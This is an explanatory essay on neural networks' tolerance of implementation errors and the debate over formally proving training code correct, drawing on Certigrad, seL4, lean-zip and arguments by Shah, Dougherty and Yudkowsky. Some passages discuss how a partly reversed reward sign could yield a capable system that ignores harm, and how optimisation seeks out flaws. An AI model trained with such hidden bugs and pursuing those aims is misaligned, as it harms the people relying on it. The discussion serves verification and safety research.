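# Neural networks' tolerance of implementation errors and the value of formal proofs about them

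## What implementation errors and formal proofs are

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs fit the data. An implementation error is any way in which a running system departs from its intended design, such as a bug in the code, a rounding error in the arithmetic, or a fault in the chip. Formal verification is the practice of proving, by machine-checkable or exhaustive reasoning, that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do, in every case the proof covers. Neural networks are an odd subject for formal verification because they often keep working despite implementation errors, only somewhat worse.

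### How a network trains

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software framework for writing and verifying neural networks, illustrates training with a model small enough to follow by hand. In its simplest version, the model multiplies each of two inputs by an adjustable weight, then adds the two products and a third adjustable number. It is trained on three examples: the input (1, 0) should give 2, (0, 1) should give −3, and (1, 1) should give −1.

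Suppose all three adjustable numbers start at zero, so that every output is zero. The loss is a single number for how wrong the outputs are, here the average of the squared differences: (4 + 9 + 1)/3, or about 4.67. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Here it comes to −2/3, 8/3 and 4/3. The update then moves every weight a little way against its gradient. With a step size of 0.2 the weights become about 0.13, −0.53 and −0.27, and the loss drops to 3.17. After many repetitions the weights approach 2, −3 and 0, which fit all three examples exactly. In symbols, each step is

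θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

where θ stands for the weights, η for the step size, L for the loss and B for the batch of examples in use. Large networks run essentially the same loop, with refinements to the update rule and billions of weights.

Two kinds of mistake in this loop have very different results. If the code halves every gradient, training slows down but still moves towards 2, −3 and 0. This is an error in the update, because the weights move wrongly but the quantity being minimised is still the intended one. If instead the code that loads the data drops the minus sign from −3, the loop correctly minimises the wrong quantity and ends at −4, −3 and 6, with a loss of zero. This is an error in the objective. It is also a silent error, meaning that it causes no crash or warning, and a programmer who looked only at the loss would think training had succeeded.

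### The layers between an intention and a running system

| Layer | In the small example |
|---|---|
| Specification | Fit the three examples with the least squared error |
| Real-number mathematics | The formulas for the loss and its gradient |
| Code | The loop that computes them and updates the weights |
| Execution | Finite-precision arithmetic on a particular chip |
| Trained weights | Numbers close to 2, −3 and 0 |
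| Behaviour | The output for a new input, such as (2, 1), which should be 1 |

Errors can occur at every layer, including the top one, the specification. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, built a training system called Certigrad and proved that it computes gradients correctly. While working on the proof, they discovered that their specification was faulty because it held only under conditions they had left out, such as every node in the network's graph having its own identifier.

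Their example of a mathematical error is a sign error in algebra. A programmer needs the average of a certain logarithm over a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In one dimension the right answer is −½(σ² + μ² + log 2π), but the programmer, working by hand, writes −μ² instead of +μ². For μ = 3 and σ = 1, this changes the result from −5.92 to 3.08. Code that implements the incorrect formula without typing mistakes will still compute the wrong quantity.

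One example of a coding error involves the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), which is common in neural networks. Its derivative is eˣ/(1 + eˣ), but the faulty program returns 1/(1 + eˣ). Both expressions equal one half at x = 0, so a test at that point would pass. At x = 3, the correct value is about 0.95, but the program returns about 0.05.

Execution errors come from rounding or from hardware that computes incorrectly. Differences in rounding and timing can affect the trained weights even when nobody has made a mistake. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, cite an experiment in which repeating the same training run on different platforms produced networks whose accuracy differed by 2.9%.

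The standard example of a failure at the layer of behaviour is an image classifier that changes its answer when someone alters the pixels by an amount no human would notice. This can happen even when every layer between the specification and the weights is correct, so it is not an implementation error in the sense defined above. A bad specification is not an implementation error either, because a system can match a poor design exactly.

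### Floating-point numbers

The mathematics of training uses real numbers, which can need infinitely many digits, but chips use floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, describe the common 32-bit format, which has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the significand (the digits). The value is the significand times two to the power of the exponent, with the sign in front.

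Because the format leaves one leading digit implicit, 23 stored bits give 24 binary digits of precision. The format can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) exactly, but the chip has to round the next one. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ therefore gives 0, whereas the 64-bit format, with 52 significand bits, gives the correct 1. The chip also has to round some fractions. One tenth has no finite binary expansion, so a weight of 0.1 is stored as roughly 0.1000000015.

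For numbers of ordinary size, each rounding shifts a value by at most about one part in 17 million. The shifts depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, which matters for proofs about networks. A hardware fault that flips a bit can do far more harm if the bit is in the exponent than if it is at the end of the significand.

### Graceful degradation

Engineers call it graceful degradation when a system loses performance roughly in proportion to the damage instead of failing outright. Conventional programs often lack this property. Binary search, the textbook method for finding an entry in a sorted list, checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, printed the 17-line version he had written for Java's standard library. One line tests whether the middle entry is less than the target. If "less than" is changed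 to "greater than" in that line, the program correctly locates only the middle entry in a list of a million different entries. For every larger target, it returns the middle position as if the target were there, and for every smaller one, it reports that the entry is missing.

A network spreads its work over many units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the result. If a thousand units in a layer contribute about equally to an output, silencing ten of them removes around one percent of the sum. A classifier picks the class with the largest output, so a change this small alters its answer only when two classes were nearly tied. A unit that contributes much more than the others could do much more damage if silenced. Measured differences between platforms are a few percentage points, which is consistent with this argument. Besides the 2.9% for repeated training,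 Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 6% difference in accuracy across a whole image-recognition pipeline, including camera noise. However, these differences come from ordinary variation rather than deliberate damage, and they cover only accuracy.

The reversed sign also makes the contrast with ordinary software look sharper than it is. Bloch published his code because it contained a bug that had gone unnoticed in Java for about nine years. The program finds the middle by adding two positions and halving the sum. This works on lists shorter than about a billion entries, but on longer lists the sum can exceed the largest integer the program can store. It then wraps round to a negative number, and the search crashes.

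### What a formal proof establishes

Bloch had learned the method from Jon Bentley, whose textbook contained the same bug along with a proof that the program was correct. Bentley's proof treated the halved sum as a true average, which is always right for mathematical integers but not always for machine integers. Proofs in general hold relative to a specification and a set of assumptions.

A formal proof is one that a machine can check. Programmers usually write it in a proof assistant, which Selsam and colleagues describe as a system that combines a programming language, a language for stating theorems and a set of tools for constructing proofs. They use Lean. For the softplus derivative, the specification is that the program's output equals the true derivative for every real x. When they try to prove this of the faulty program, Lean reduces the task to showing that 1/(1 + eˣ) equals eˣ/(1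 + eˣ). This is false, so it can't be proved, but the right-hand side is the correct code. Because the proof has to cover every x, it exposes an error that a test at x = 0 would have missed.

The value of a proof depends on what the specification includes. In 2026 ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression software. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. That theorem alone would also hold for a program that compressed nothing and left the data unchanged. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip with more than 105 million runs on automatically generated inputs. The runs found no memory faults in the verified code. They did expose a bug in the part that reads archive files, about which the agents had proved nothing,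 and another in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on.

The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, are unusually explicit about their assumptions. Klein (2009) claimed a proof of everything except the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware. Later work removed the compiler from that list for some processors. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the code still trusted without proof includes some 340 lines of assembly on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of boot code, among other things, and the proof's predictions no longer apply if a cosmic ray changes the memory. The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects in its 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code. This is the developers' own account, but it agrees with the independent attack on lean-zip,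 which also found bugs in the parts that the proofs didn't cover.

### Designs, code and trained networks

Proofs about learning systems come in three kinds, which are easy to confuse because people describe all of them as proving that a system is safe or correct.

A proof about a design concerns the specification or the mathematics, not the code. The seL4 project has proved that its specification prevents one application from changing another's data without permission. A separate proof shows that the kernel's C code behaves as the specification requires. Both proofs are needed to conclude that the running kernel prevents such changes, and the conclusion holds only under the assumptions above.

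In machine learning, Certigrad has a proof that code matches design. Certigrad estimates gradients by random sampling, and its theorem is that the average of the estimates equals the true gradient:

E[estimated gradient] = ∇ E[loss]

This holds for any network that meets the theorem's conditions, whatever its data or purpose. It rules out the wrong softplus derivative but doesn't show how the network will behave once trained.

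A proof about a trained network takes the finished weights as given. It has the form "for every input x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))", where f is the network, P describes a range of inputs and Q is a condition on the outputs. The oldest benchmark, which Cordeiro and colleagues describe, is a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. It selects one of five advisories based on five measurements, such as distance and relative speed. One property to check is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Whether a network passes or fails this check doesn't show whether the code that trained it was correct.

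### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". Szász and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone, because a verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete.

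Many practical verifiers give up completeness for speed. They carry ranges through the network instead of single numbers, and the ranges come out wider than necessary. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a simple range calculation treats the two occurrences of x as independent and gives −1 to 1. A verifier using this calculation can't rule out a result below −½, so it returns "unknown". This wastes effort, but it is less serious than unsoundness, which can lead a verifier to certify a dangerous system.

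Proof assistants must be sound too. The release notes of Lean (2026) for 28 July describe a repair to its kernel, the small program that checks every proof. Before the repair, a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, and therefore of any statement. Lean's notes for 22 July describe a repair to a different flaw with the same effect. Patrick Hulin had found that flaw with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol.

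Soundness also always applies to a particular object. Most network verifiers analyze the network as if it computed with real numbers, but the network that runs uses floating-point arithmetic. This difference is the implementation gap.

Researchers disagree about whether exact proofs about the code and mathematics of learning systems are worth the effort. The answer depends on which errors training compensates for and whether people would find the rest without proofs. It also depends on whether a system that still performs well despite an error is also still safe, and whether a proof still holds for the system that finally runs.

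## The view that proofs of code add little safety

Some AI safety researchers think that proofs about the code of learning systems would do little to prevent the outcomes they worry about most. In June 2020 Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, proposed formal verification as a promising field, partly because it might yield AI systems with provable safety properties. Rohin Shah, who now heads Google DeepMind's team for the safety of artificial general intelligence, replied that he did not see how such work would have an impact. He thought formal verification was good for catching bugs in the implementation of an idea, but that such bugs were not the main source of risk from AI.

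### A safe design with faulty code

Shah distinguished proving that a design is safe from proving that the code matches the design. Researchers usually prove things about designs with ordinary written mathematics, which Shah judged to be several orders of magnitude easier than verifying a system directly in a proof assistant. They mostly use formal verification to show that code matches its design, and for complex systems they often take the specification from a written proof.

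His main claim is that once researchers have a proof about the design, a mistake in the code is very unlikely to produce an AI that optimises against people. Shah gave no formula, but the risk that a proof of the code could remove is roughly a product of four probabilities, each of which assumes the ones before it:

P(the design is safe) × P(the code has a bug) × P(the bug turns the system against people) × P(nobody catches it in time)

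A perfect proof of the code would reduce the probability of a bug to zero. But Shah thinks the last two probabilities are so small that the product is tiny even if every large program has bugs. A proof of the code also would not reduce the separate risk that the design is unsafe.

He struggled to think of any bug that would make an otherwise safe, powerful AI system turn on people. His best candidate was a reversed sign on the reward, the number that training tries to increase, but he expected the developers to notice it long before the system became a threat. This is plausible if the whole reward is reversed, because the error affects the system from the start of training, while it is still weak. An assistant rewarded for bad answers will give bad answers in every test.

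Developers are less likely to notice a sign error if it reverses only part of the reward. Suppose the reward is S + H, where S measures success at the task and H measures how well the system avoids harm. If a bug changes this to S − H, the system still learns the task, and a developer who tests only its skill will see nothing wrong. Researchers at OpenAI have made a sign error in the reward for a real training run.

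Shah acknowledged that a bug might turn the instruction "call Russia" into a nuclear launch, but he thought this unlikely and not specific to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. He also accepted that formal verification could be valuable in cybersecurity. He conceded that his answer wasn't very compelling, because it is hard to prove a negative. Another participant in the discussion agreed with him, recalling a conference on formal mathematics where every practical application involved catching implementation bugs, such as those in air traffic control software.

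### Networks that worked despite their faults

Stories about networks that kept working despite bugs give Shah's view some support. If bugs mostly make a network a little worse at its job, they seem unlikely to give it a new and hostile aim. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) collects several of these stories with their original sources.

The oldest anecdote is about SNARC, a learning machine that Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built at Harvard in 1951. It had about 300 vacuum tubes and stored what it learned by turning 40 control knobs. It simulated a rat learning to get through a maze, though an accident in the electronics allowed several rats to run at once. Minsky told Jeremy Bernstein, who profiled him for *The New Yorker* in 1981, that some part of the machine was usually broken and that he didn't think they had ever fully debugged it. He said it still worked because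 its wiring was random, so losing one neuron made little difference.

Bernard Widrow had a similar experience with Madaline I, an early neural network that he built at Stanford around 1962. In an article for *Stanford Today* in autumn 1963, which Liu quotes, Widrow recalled that his group finished the machine late on the night before a technical meeting. The next day it told apart some complex patterns. The group later discovered that about a fourth of the circuitry was defective, with backwards connections, short circuits and poor solder joints. Widrow concluded that the machine could adapt around its own flaws, though with reduced capacity.

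Faults in modern networks are more often in the code. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2019) describes a program that mirrors some of its training images to add variety but doesn't change the labels to match. If the labels are "left" and "right", half the examples may then be wrong. The network can still do well, because it can learn to detect which images are mirrored and reverse its answers for those. Karpathy also describes code that accidentally mixes information between separate examples, and says the network usually learns to ignore data from the other examples. He writes that when a network's setup contains a mistake, "most of the time it will train but silently work a bit worse."

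Shawn Presser and Gwern Branwen encountered a bug of this sort in code for BigGAN, an image generator that DeepMind had published in 2018. Their informal group, Tensorfork, trained its own versions using a Google code library. Branwen (2022) recounts in *GANs Didn’t Fail, They Were Abandoned* that these models learned but never matched the original. The cause was gamma, a multiplier that scales the signals inside the network. It should start near one, but the library started it near zero, which at first shrank the signals almost to nothing. In one run on about 110 million images, the faulty version still improved steadily, though its pictures were poor, partly because the group stopped training it early.

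Presser, who publishes code as shawwn, gives a one-line fix that adds 1 to gamma. He is harsher than Branwen about the unfixed code and writes that Google's version of BigGAN-Deep, a variant of the model, "never worked". Whether the bug is an example of tolerance therefore depends on how bad a network's results must be to count as a failure.

These are all anecdotes. Minsky was speaking thirty years after the event, and neither he nor Widrow reported how much better his machine worked after it was repaired. People also tell such stories because they are surprising, and few people write about a network that couldn't learn at all because of a bug and was then repaired or abandoned.

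Liu includes cases in which small errors mattered more. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards of OpenAI wrote in 2018 that getting seemingly small details right made the difference between a game-playing agent that never left the first room and one that could pass the first level. In a Berkeley course that Liu took in 2022, the starter code trained a simulated running robot on its past experience in a fixed order instead of a random one. The pass mark was 300, and Liu's scores fluctuated between 250 and 300. After one line was corrected, they rose smoothly to 350.

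The stories also count against Shah's other expectation, that people would catch a dangerous bug in time. Widrow's group showed off its machine before discovering the defects, and Tensorfork had disbanded by the time Presser found the wrong multiplier. Karpathy concludes from silent bugs that people who train networks must be patient, thorough and even paranoid. In one of his examples, which counts especially strongly against Shah's view, a programmer means to cap the size of the gradients but caps the loss instead. A small change in the weights then no longer changes the recorded loss on any training example whose loss exceeds the cap, so the network never learns from the cases it finds hardest. Those cases may be rare enough to leave its average score almost unchanged.

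A defender of Shah can reply that these bugs escaped notice because they did so little harm, and that a system working against its developers would be far more conspicuous. Tensorfork knew that something was wrong long before it found the cause, and developers who see a worrying symptom can hold back a system without understanding it. This reply works for bugs with visible symptoms, but not for a bug that harms only behaviour that nobody tests.

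### When precise implementation matters

In 2021, Quinn Dougherty, a programmer who enjoyed working with proof assistants, examined whether experts in formal verification tools could help prevent an AI catastrophe. He estimated a probability of between two thirds and three quarters that they could not. He left information security out of the analysis.

One of Dougherty's reasons is that a proof needs a specification, and nobody has one for a safe AI system beyond vague phrases such as "not killing everybody". He saw three possible futures: researchers write a specification that software can use, they write one that is too hard to turn into software, or they never write one. Formal verification of the whole system is practical only in the first case, although he thought proofs about particular components might still be worth having.

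Dougherty's other main reason was that he found slow AI failures a more convincing threat than sudden ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has argued that code should never be able to hurt its makers, whatever the value of unknowns such as how fast an AI can improve itself. If a single mistake could kill everyone, even a small chance of a bug is unacceptable, and proofs of code are valuable. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has described a slower failure, in which harm builds up from the average behaviour of many systems that pursue slightly wrong aims. Fewer bugs would not prevent that, because the systems would be doing what their designers built them to do.

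He also doubted that developers would use the proofs. In a story he wrote to test the idea, researchers solve alignment by 2035, and companies soon sell products based on the solution. But the companies don't fully understand the solution, and when their code encounters an error, it silently falls back on an older, less safe method. In 2043 a researcher publishes a way to certify the products, but by then they are everywhere and nobody acts on the paper. Proofs of code could have prevented the harm if they had arrived earlier, so the story partly supports working on them in advance. Dougherty thought the weakest point was the assumption that an expert could get the software industry to adopt them.

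The history of formal methods gave him some support. Tony Hoare, one of the field's pioneers, admitted in 1995 that he had been wrong to predict ten years earlier that programmers would welcome formal methods as software became larger and more critical. He attributed nearly all the serious failures that had occurred to poor analysis of requirements or poor management. A program that correctly implements the wrong requirements is a failure of design in Shah's sense. However, Dougherty wondered whether Hoare would have written the same after seeing the scale of later software.

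### Proofs about the trained weights

Shah and Dougherty were mostly discussing proofs about code. An alternative is to prove things about the finished network, since its weights determine what it does. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this is hopeless for large models. He maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. He stresses that he likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of approaches, but he thinks its advocates claim too much.

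He points out that even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He adds that proofs that ignore the implementation gap are irrelevant to the network that runs. That is too strong for proofs that leave a margin larger than the rounding errors. But a rounding error that barely affects a network's accuracy can invalidate a proof with no margin.

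Hatfield-Dodds sees a larger difficulty in the gap between any formal model and reality. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that a verifier should prove an AI system safe relative to a safety specification and a mathematical model of the world. He replies that this only moves the problem to showing that the model of the world is accurate enough. His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines that make DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and Hatfield-Dodds guesses that such proofs would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong and why.

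These objections don't apply to every proof about a learning system. Certigrad's theorem about gradients involves no model of the outside world and doesn't depend on the trained weights. The relevant objection to such a proof is Shah's, that the bugs it rules out wouldn't have made the system dangerous.

### Replies to Shah

Much later, someone who had done undergraduate research with proof assistants argued in reply to Shah that written proofs are wrong fairly often, so with stakes this high it could be important to check the proof about the design by machine as well. The faulty specification that Certigrad's developers found this way is a small example. The reply weakens Shah's case for relying on written mathematics, but not his claim about bugs in code.

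The same person doubted that design and implementation would always separate cleanly, but did not develop the point. Learning systems give some reason for the doubt, because nobody designs a neural network's weights directly. The weights depend on the data, the training code and the order in which a chip adds numbers. A written proof that the trained network will be honest, for example, might have to account for details that Shah's scheme assigns to the implementation.

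Another participant suggested a plan centered on formal verification. People would define alignment formally, build a very simple first generation of AI agents and prove that it meets the definition. Each generation would then have to prove that the next one meets it too. A small program could check these proofs even if no human could have found them. The plan's author didn't claim that any step was easy or even plausible, and in 2022 added that formal verification did not look like a promising career. The hardest step may be defining alignment, the same missing specification that Dougherty worried about.

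Shah's argument about effort is more outdated than his other arguments. He described the automation in proof assistants as useful mainly for steps so obvious that a written proof would leave them out. Dougherty also treated human labour as a limit on the size of verified projects, and the largest he knew of was seL4. AI agents have since written and verified lean-zip. Proofs that take less work are worth writing for smaller benefits, but they don't make a bug in training code any more dangerous than Shah thought.

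In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah still considered catastrophic misalignment plausible but not the default outcome. He doesn't return to formal verification in the published highlights, but he does say that how "evil" a model is could change considerably from one version to the next, because small changes in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, could have big effects. He was talking about differences between versions rather than bugs, but a bug in post-training is also a small change, though an unintended one, so his remark makes it harder to assume that bugs don't affect a system's aims. Shah's answer is to test each model before release whenever the case for its safety depends on its not being evil. If small changes can have such large effects, his argument against proofs of code depends mostly on how well those tests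 work.

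## The view that training code should be proved correct

Neural networks' tolerance of implementation errors also supports the opposite of Shah's conclusion. If a network with a bug trains almost as well as one without, its developers can't detect the bug from its results and need another way to find it. Selsam and colleagues made this argument in 2017, three years before Shah's exchange with Koehler, and built Certigrad to show that a proof could find such bugs.

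### How other problems hide bugs

When a training run performs poorly, a bug is one of many possible causes. Selsam and colleagues also list noisy data, a poor choice of model, a loss that is hard to minimise, a weak search method and numerical instability. Developers meet these problems so often that they tend to blame one of them, and a bug can go undetected indefinitely. Programs that use random numbers are even harder to check. A bug in one may only change how often each result comes up, and a developer may need a purpose-built statistical test to detect it.

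The Certigrad paper gives a real example from Theano, an early neural network library that was then almost ten years old. Someone had reported a model whose loss kept growing in the middle of training. Theano's team agreed that this was probably a bug only after experiments and comparisons with other systems. When the paper appeared, nobody had found the cause or worked out which other models it affected.

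Random variation between training runs can hide a bug. Suppose a model's accuracy has a standard deviation of one percentage point across runs, and a bug lowers the average by half a point. By a rough calculation, a developer would have to train about 63 copies with the bug and 63 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Training that many copies of a large model is unaffordable. The experiment also requires a version without the bug, and a developer who had one wouldn't need the experiment.

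Evidence from large language models supports the claim that a training run that looks normal can hide serious mistakes. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that Amazon uses to check training before a long run begins. In September and October 2026 they used it to find 61 problems across five models and three training frameworks. Of these, 32 were silent errors, meaning that the loss kept falling despite them.

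However, they found all 61 without proofs. Plumbline compares each part of a training run with a trusted reference, such as an independent implementation of the same model. Developers who distrust the loss curve therefore have other tests. These tests have limits that a proof doesn't. Plumbline accepts a gradient if its error is no more than four times the ordinary variation from rounding and repeated runs, so it can miss smaller errors. It also can't detect a bug that the tested code shares with the reference. A proof compares the code with the mathematics and allows no error.

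### How Certigrad was built

Certigrad trains models that contain random steps. The one that Selsam and colleagues tested was a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and to reconstruct the image from them. In a simplified version, the weights W₁ turn the image x into a list of means. The program then draws random numbers z from bell curves with those means, and the weights W₂ turn z into a reconstruction. The loss is the average cost of the reconstruction over all possible draws:

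L(W₁, W₂) = E[cost(x, sigmoid(W₂z))], where z ~ N(softplus(W₁x), I)

Here N(softplus(W₁x), I) stands for the bell curves, each with variance 1, and the sigmoid function maps every output to a value between 0 and 1.

Because no program can average over infinitely many draws, Certigrad makes one draw, works backwards through the steps to find the gradient for that draw, and uses the result as an estimate. The theorem guarantees that these estimates equal the true gradient on average. A developer with a new network only has to show that it meets the theorem's conditions, and Certigrad includes a program that usually does this automatically.

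Selsam and colleagues wrote the program and the proof together. Their first version of the gradient calculation returned zero for every input. When they tried to prove it correct, Lean displayed what remained to be proved, and they used this to work out what the program should return. They extended the program until the proof succeeded. This version was slow because it handled one weight at a time and kept recomputing the same values. They then wrote a faster version that stored those values, and tried to prove that it always agreed with the slow one. The code for storing values was short and simple, but attempting the proof exposed two mistakes in it, one conceptual and one syntactic.

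These two bugs are the paper's best evidence for the method, because experts made them by accident in easy code. But they don't show that a proof was necessary, since running both versions on a few hundred random graphs and comparing the answers might have exposed the same mistakes.

### The softplus proof

The softplus example shows on a small scale how a failed proof leads to a repair. The faulty program returns 1/(1 + eˣ) instead of eˣ/(1 + eˣ). The programmer tells Lean to consider an arbitrary x, replace the function names with their definitions, and simplify the derivative with the known rules for logarithms, exponentials and sums. This leaves the false equation 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), so the proof fails. Once the programmer copies the correct expression into the program, the same commands complete the proof.

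| x | Faulty program | True derivative |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Zero is a natural place to test because the answer is easy to work out by hand, but the faulty program would fail almost any other test. At x = 2, a developer can estimate the slope without knowing the formula for the derivative, by computing softplus at 1.99 and 2.01 and dividing the difference by 0.02. This gives 0.88, while the program returns 0.12.

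A simple test can also find the sign error in the bell-curve formula. In Selsam and colleagues' story, the programmer confirms the error by comparing the formula with an average of random samples. Knowing where to look takes time, because the programmer first sees disappointing plots and has to rule out many other explanations. A proof has the advantage of checking every procedure it covers, including those that nobody suspects.

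### The comparison with TensorFlow

Before training the autoencoder, Selsam and colleagues made two changes to its mathematics and proved that neither altered the loss. One replaced an average over random draws with an exact formula, using the kind of algebra in which the sign error arose. The other changed how the program draws z from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The program now draws ε from the standard bell curve and computes z = μ + σε. This gives z the same distribution, but the weights now affect it only through ordinary arithmetic, which makes the gradient estimates less noisy.

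They trained the model on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in both Certigrad and TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. The loss fell at the same rate in both systems, and Certigrad took 7% longer for each pass through the data. The proof adds nothing to the running time because Lean checks it once, during development. Certigrad uses an existing library, Eigen, for the slowest work, multiplying matrices.

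The experiment shows that verified training was practical for a small network as early as 2017. But it is also slight evidence that a proof isn't needed, because TensorFlow had no proof and did equally well.

### What Certigrad's theorem leaves out

The theorem depends on axioms that Selsam and colleagues assumed without proof, including basic facts about real numbers, gradients and integrals. One false axiom can make every statement provable. For example, if someone assumes that x/x = 1 without excluding zero, then 0 = 0 × 1 = 0 × (0/0) = (0 × 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1. The first draft of Certigrad used axioms with missing conditions to save work. Repairing them later added two conditions to the specification but didn't change the program. Selsam and colleagues argue that an honest developer is very unlikely to exploit a false axiom by accident, though an automated search for proofs might be more likely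 to find one.

The proof also doesn't cover Eigen or rounding. It concerns matrix operations defined in Lean, so it applies to the running program only if Eigen's operations give the same results. The paper acknowledges that replacing real numbers with floating-point numbers technically invalidates the specification, but it treats rounding as a separate and well-understood kind of error.

Even within those limits, being right on average is a strange standard for a system that tolerates errors. If the true gradient is 1, a program that returns 1,001 half the time and −999 the other half meets the specification, but training with it would be hopeless. Training would work well with a program that always returns 0.999, even though that program violates the specification.

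The theorem also takes the loss as given, so it doesn't rule out errors in the objective such as the dropped minus sign.

### Later verified code

Later projects have proved more and relied on fewer assumptions. Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics maintained by Lean's users, now contains proofs of the derivative rules that Certigrad had to assume. *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU* (Koonce, 2026) uses Mathlib to prove that the gradient calculations of several well-known image networks are correct, without adding any axioms. Koonce has trained these networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and reports that, as with Certigrad, an unproved library did about as well. By his own figures, the networks' accuracy is within 0.2 percentage points of the same networks in Google's JAX library, apart from one side project that did slightly better than its JAX version.

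In *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, Koonce connects the proofs to the code that runs by storing each gradient calculation as a data structure in Lean and proving that it represents the right derivative. A small program then prints the same structure as code for a compiler. He can't prove the printer and the compiler correct, so he tests them against other implementations. He also checks the book's formulas numerically, since Lean would accept a correct theorem even if the text beside it gave a different formula.

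One of Koonce's demonstrations shows that correct gradients imply little about the finished model. A network that classifies plant leaves scores 99.57% on laboratory photographs and 17.80% on photographs from the field.

In *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean*, Shahin (2026) instead uses an unverified program that finds derivatives and produces a proof with each answer. For log(3/x), for example, it returns an expression equal to −1/x, the condition that x isn't zero, and a proof that the answer is right under that condition. The program handles only functions of one variable. It succeeded on all 500 randomly generated test functions, with a median time of 0.18 seconds, but one of the proofs is useless because it applies only where a product that includes the factor 84 + (−84) isn't zero, which is nowhere. Shahin also cites an earlier proof, written in the proof assistant Coq, that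 the whole differentiation tool Odyssée is correct for a subset of Fortran programs.

In some of these systems, a missing condition stops the program from compiling. The developer of SciLean, a scientific computing library for Lean, gives an example from physics in *SciLean language*. Unless the programmer states that a certain parameter isn't zero, Lean can't prove that the energy formula is smooth, and it reports an error. TorchLean also requires programmers to state their assumptions, and George and colleagues prove backpropagation correct for it under stated conditions. LeanDojo's *Autograd Proofs* describes this style of proof as "slower to author, but easier to audit."

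Researchers have also worked on verifying the code that divides the work of the largest models among many chips. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes TrainVerify, which starts from a description of the model as if it ran on one machine and proves that the divided version is mathematically equivalent. To keep the proof manageable, TrainVerify checks one stage at a time and shrinks the arrays of numbers involved. The proof doesn't establish that the original description is right, but it covers code that gets more complicated as training runs get larger.

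### The argument from computer security

A separate argument for exactness is that rare flaws become dangerous when something searches for them. Yudkowsky makes this argument in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He builds on Schneier's *The Security Mindset* (2008), which describes security experts as people who can't help noticing how things might go wrong. When a friend was surprised that a toy company would post live ants to its customers, Schneier was more interested that it would post them to anyone a customer named.

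The dialogue describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a random input has a one in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of doing so, and testing a billion random inputs a second wouldn't turn up a bad one before the end of the universe. But someone who understands the program might construct one deliberately. Yudkowsky stresses that the danger comes from optimisation and doesn't require an enemy, because any process that selects strongly for certain outcomes can push a system into states its designers never considered.

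Training is such a process, and the sign error in the bell-curve formula shows how it can find a flaw. A variational autoencoder is trained to increase the value of that formula, along with other terms. The correct value falls as the mean μ moves away from zero, which keeps the means small. With the wrong sign, the value rises without limit, from 3.08 at μ = 3 to 48.58 at μ = 10 when σ = 1, so this term pushes the means outwards during training.

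MIRI's dialogue also warns against dismissing failures that look harmless. Companies used to send emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Someone registered the domain and received messages that included bank statements. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat any bug that might crash it as a critical security hole, because a crash means they have misunderstood their own code. By this standard, a bug that lowers a network's accuracy by half a point needs an explanation, even if the loss doesn't matter in practice.

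Yudkowsky's main remedy is to rely on fewer assumptions. For example, a system that stores passwords only in a scrambled form that nobody can reverse doesn't depend on keeping the password file secret. Formal proofs force developers to state assumptions they hadn't noticed, such as the conditions missing from Certigrad's first specification, but they don't make the remaining assumptions true.

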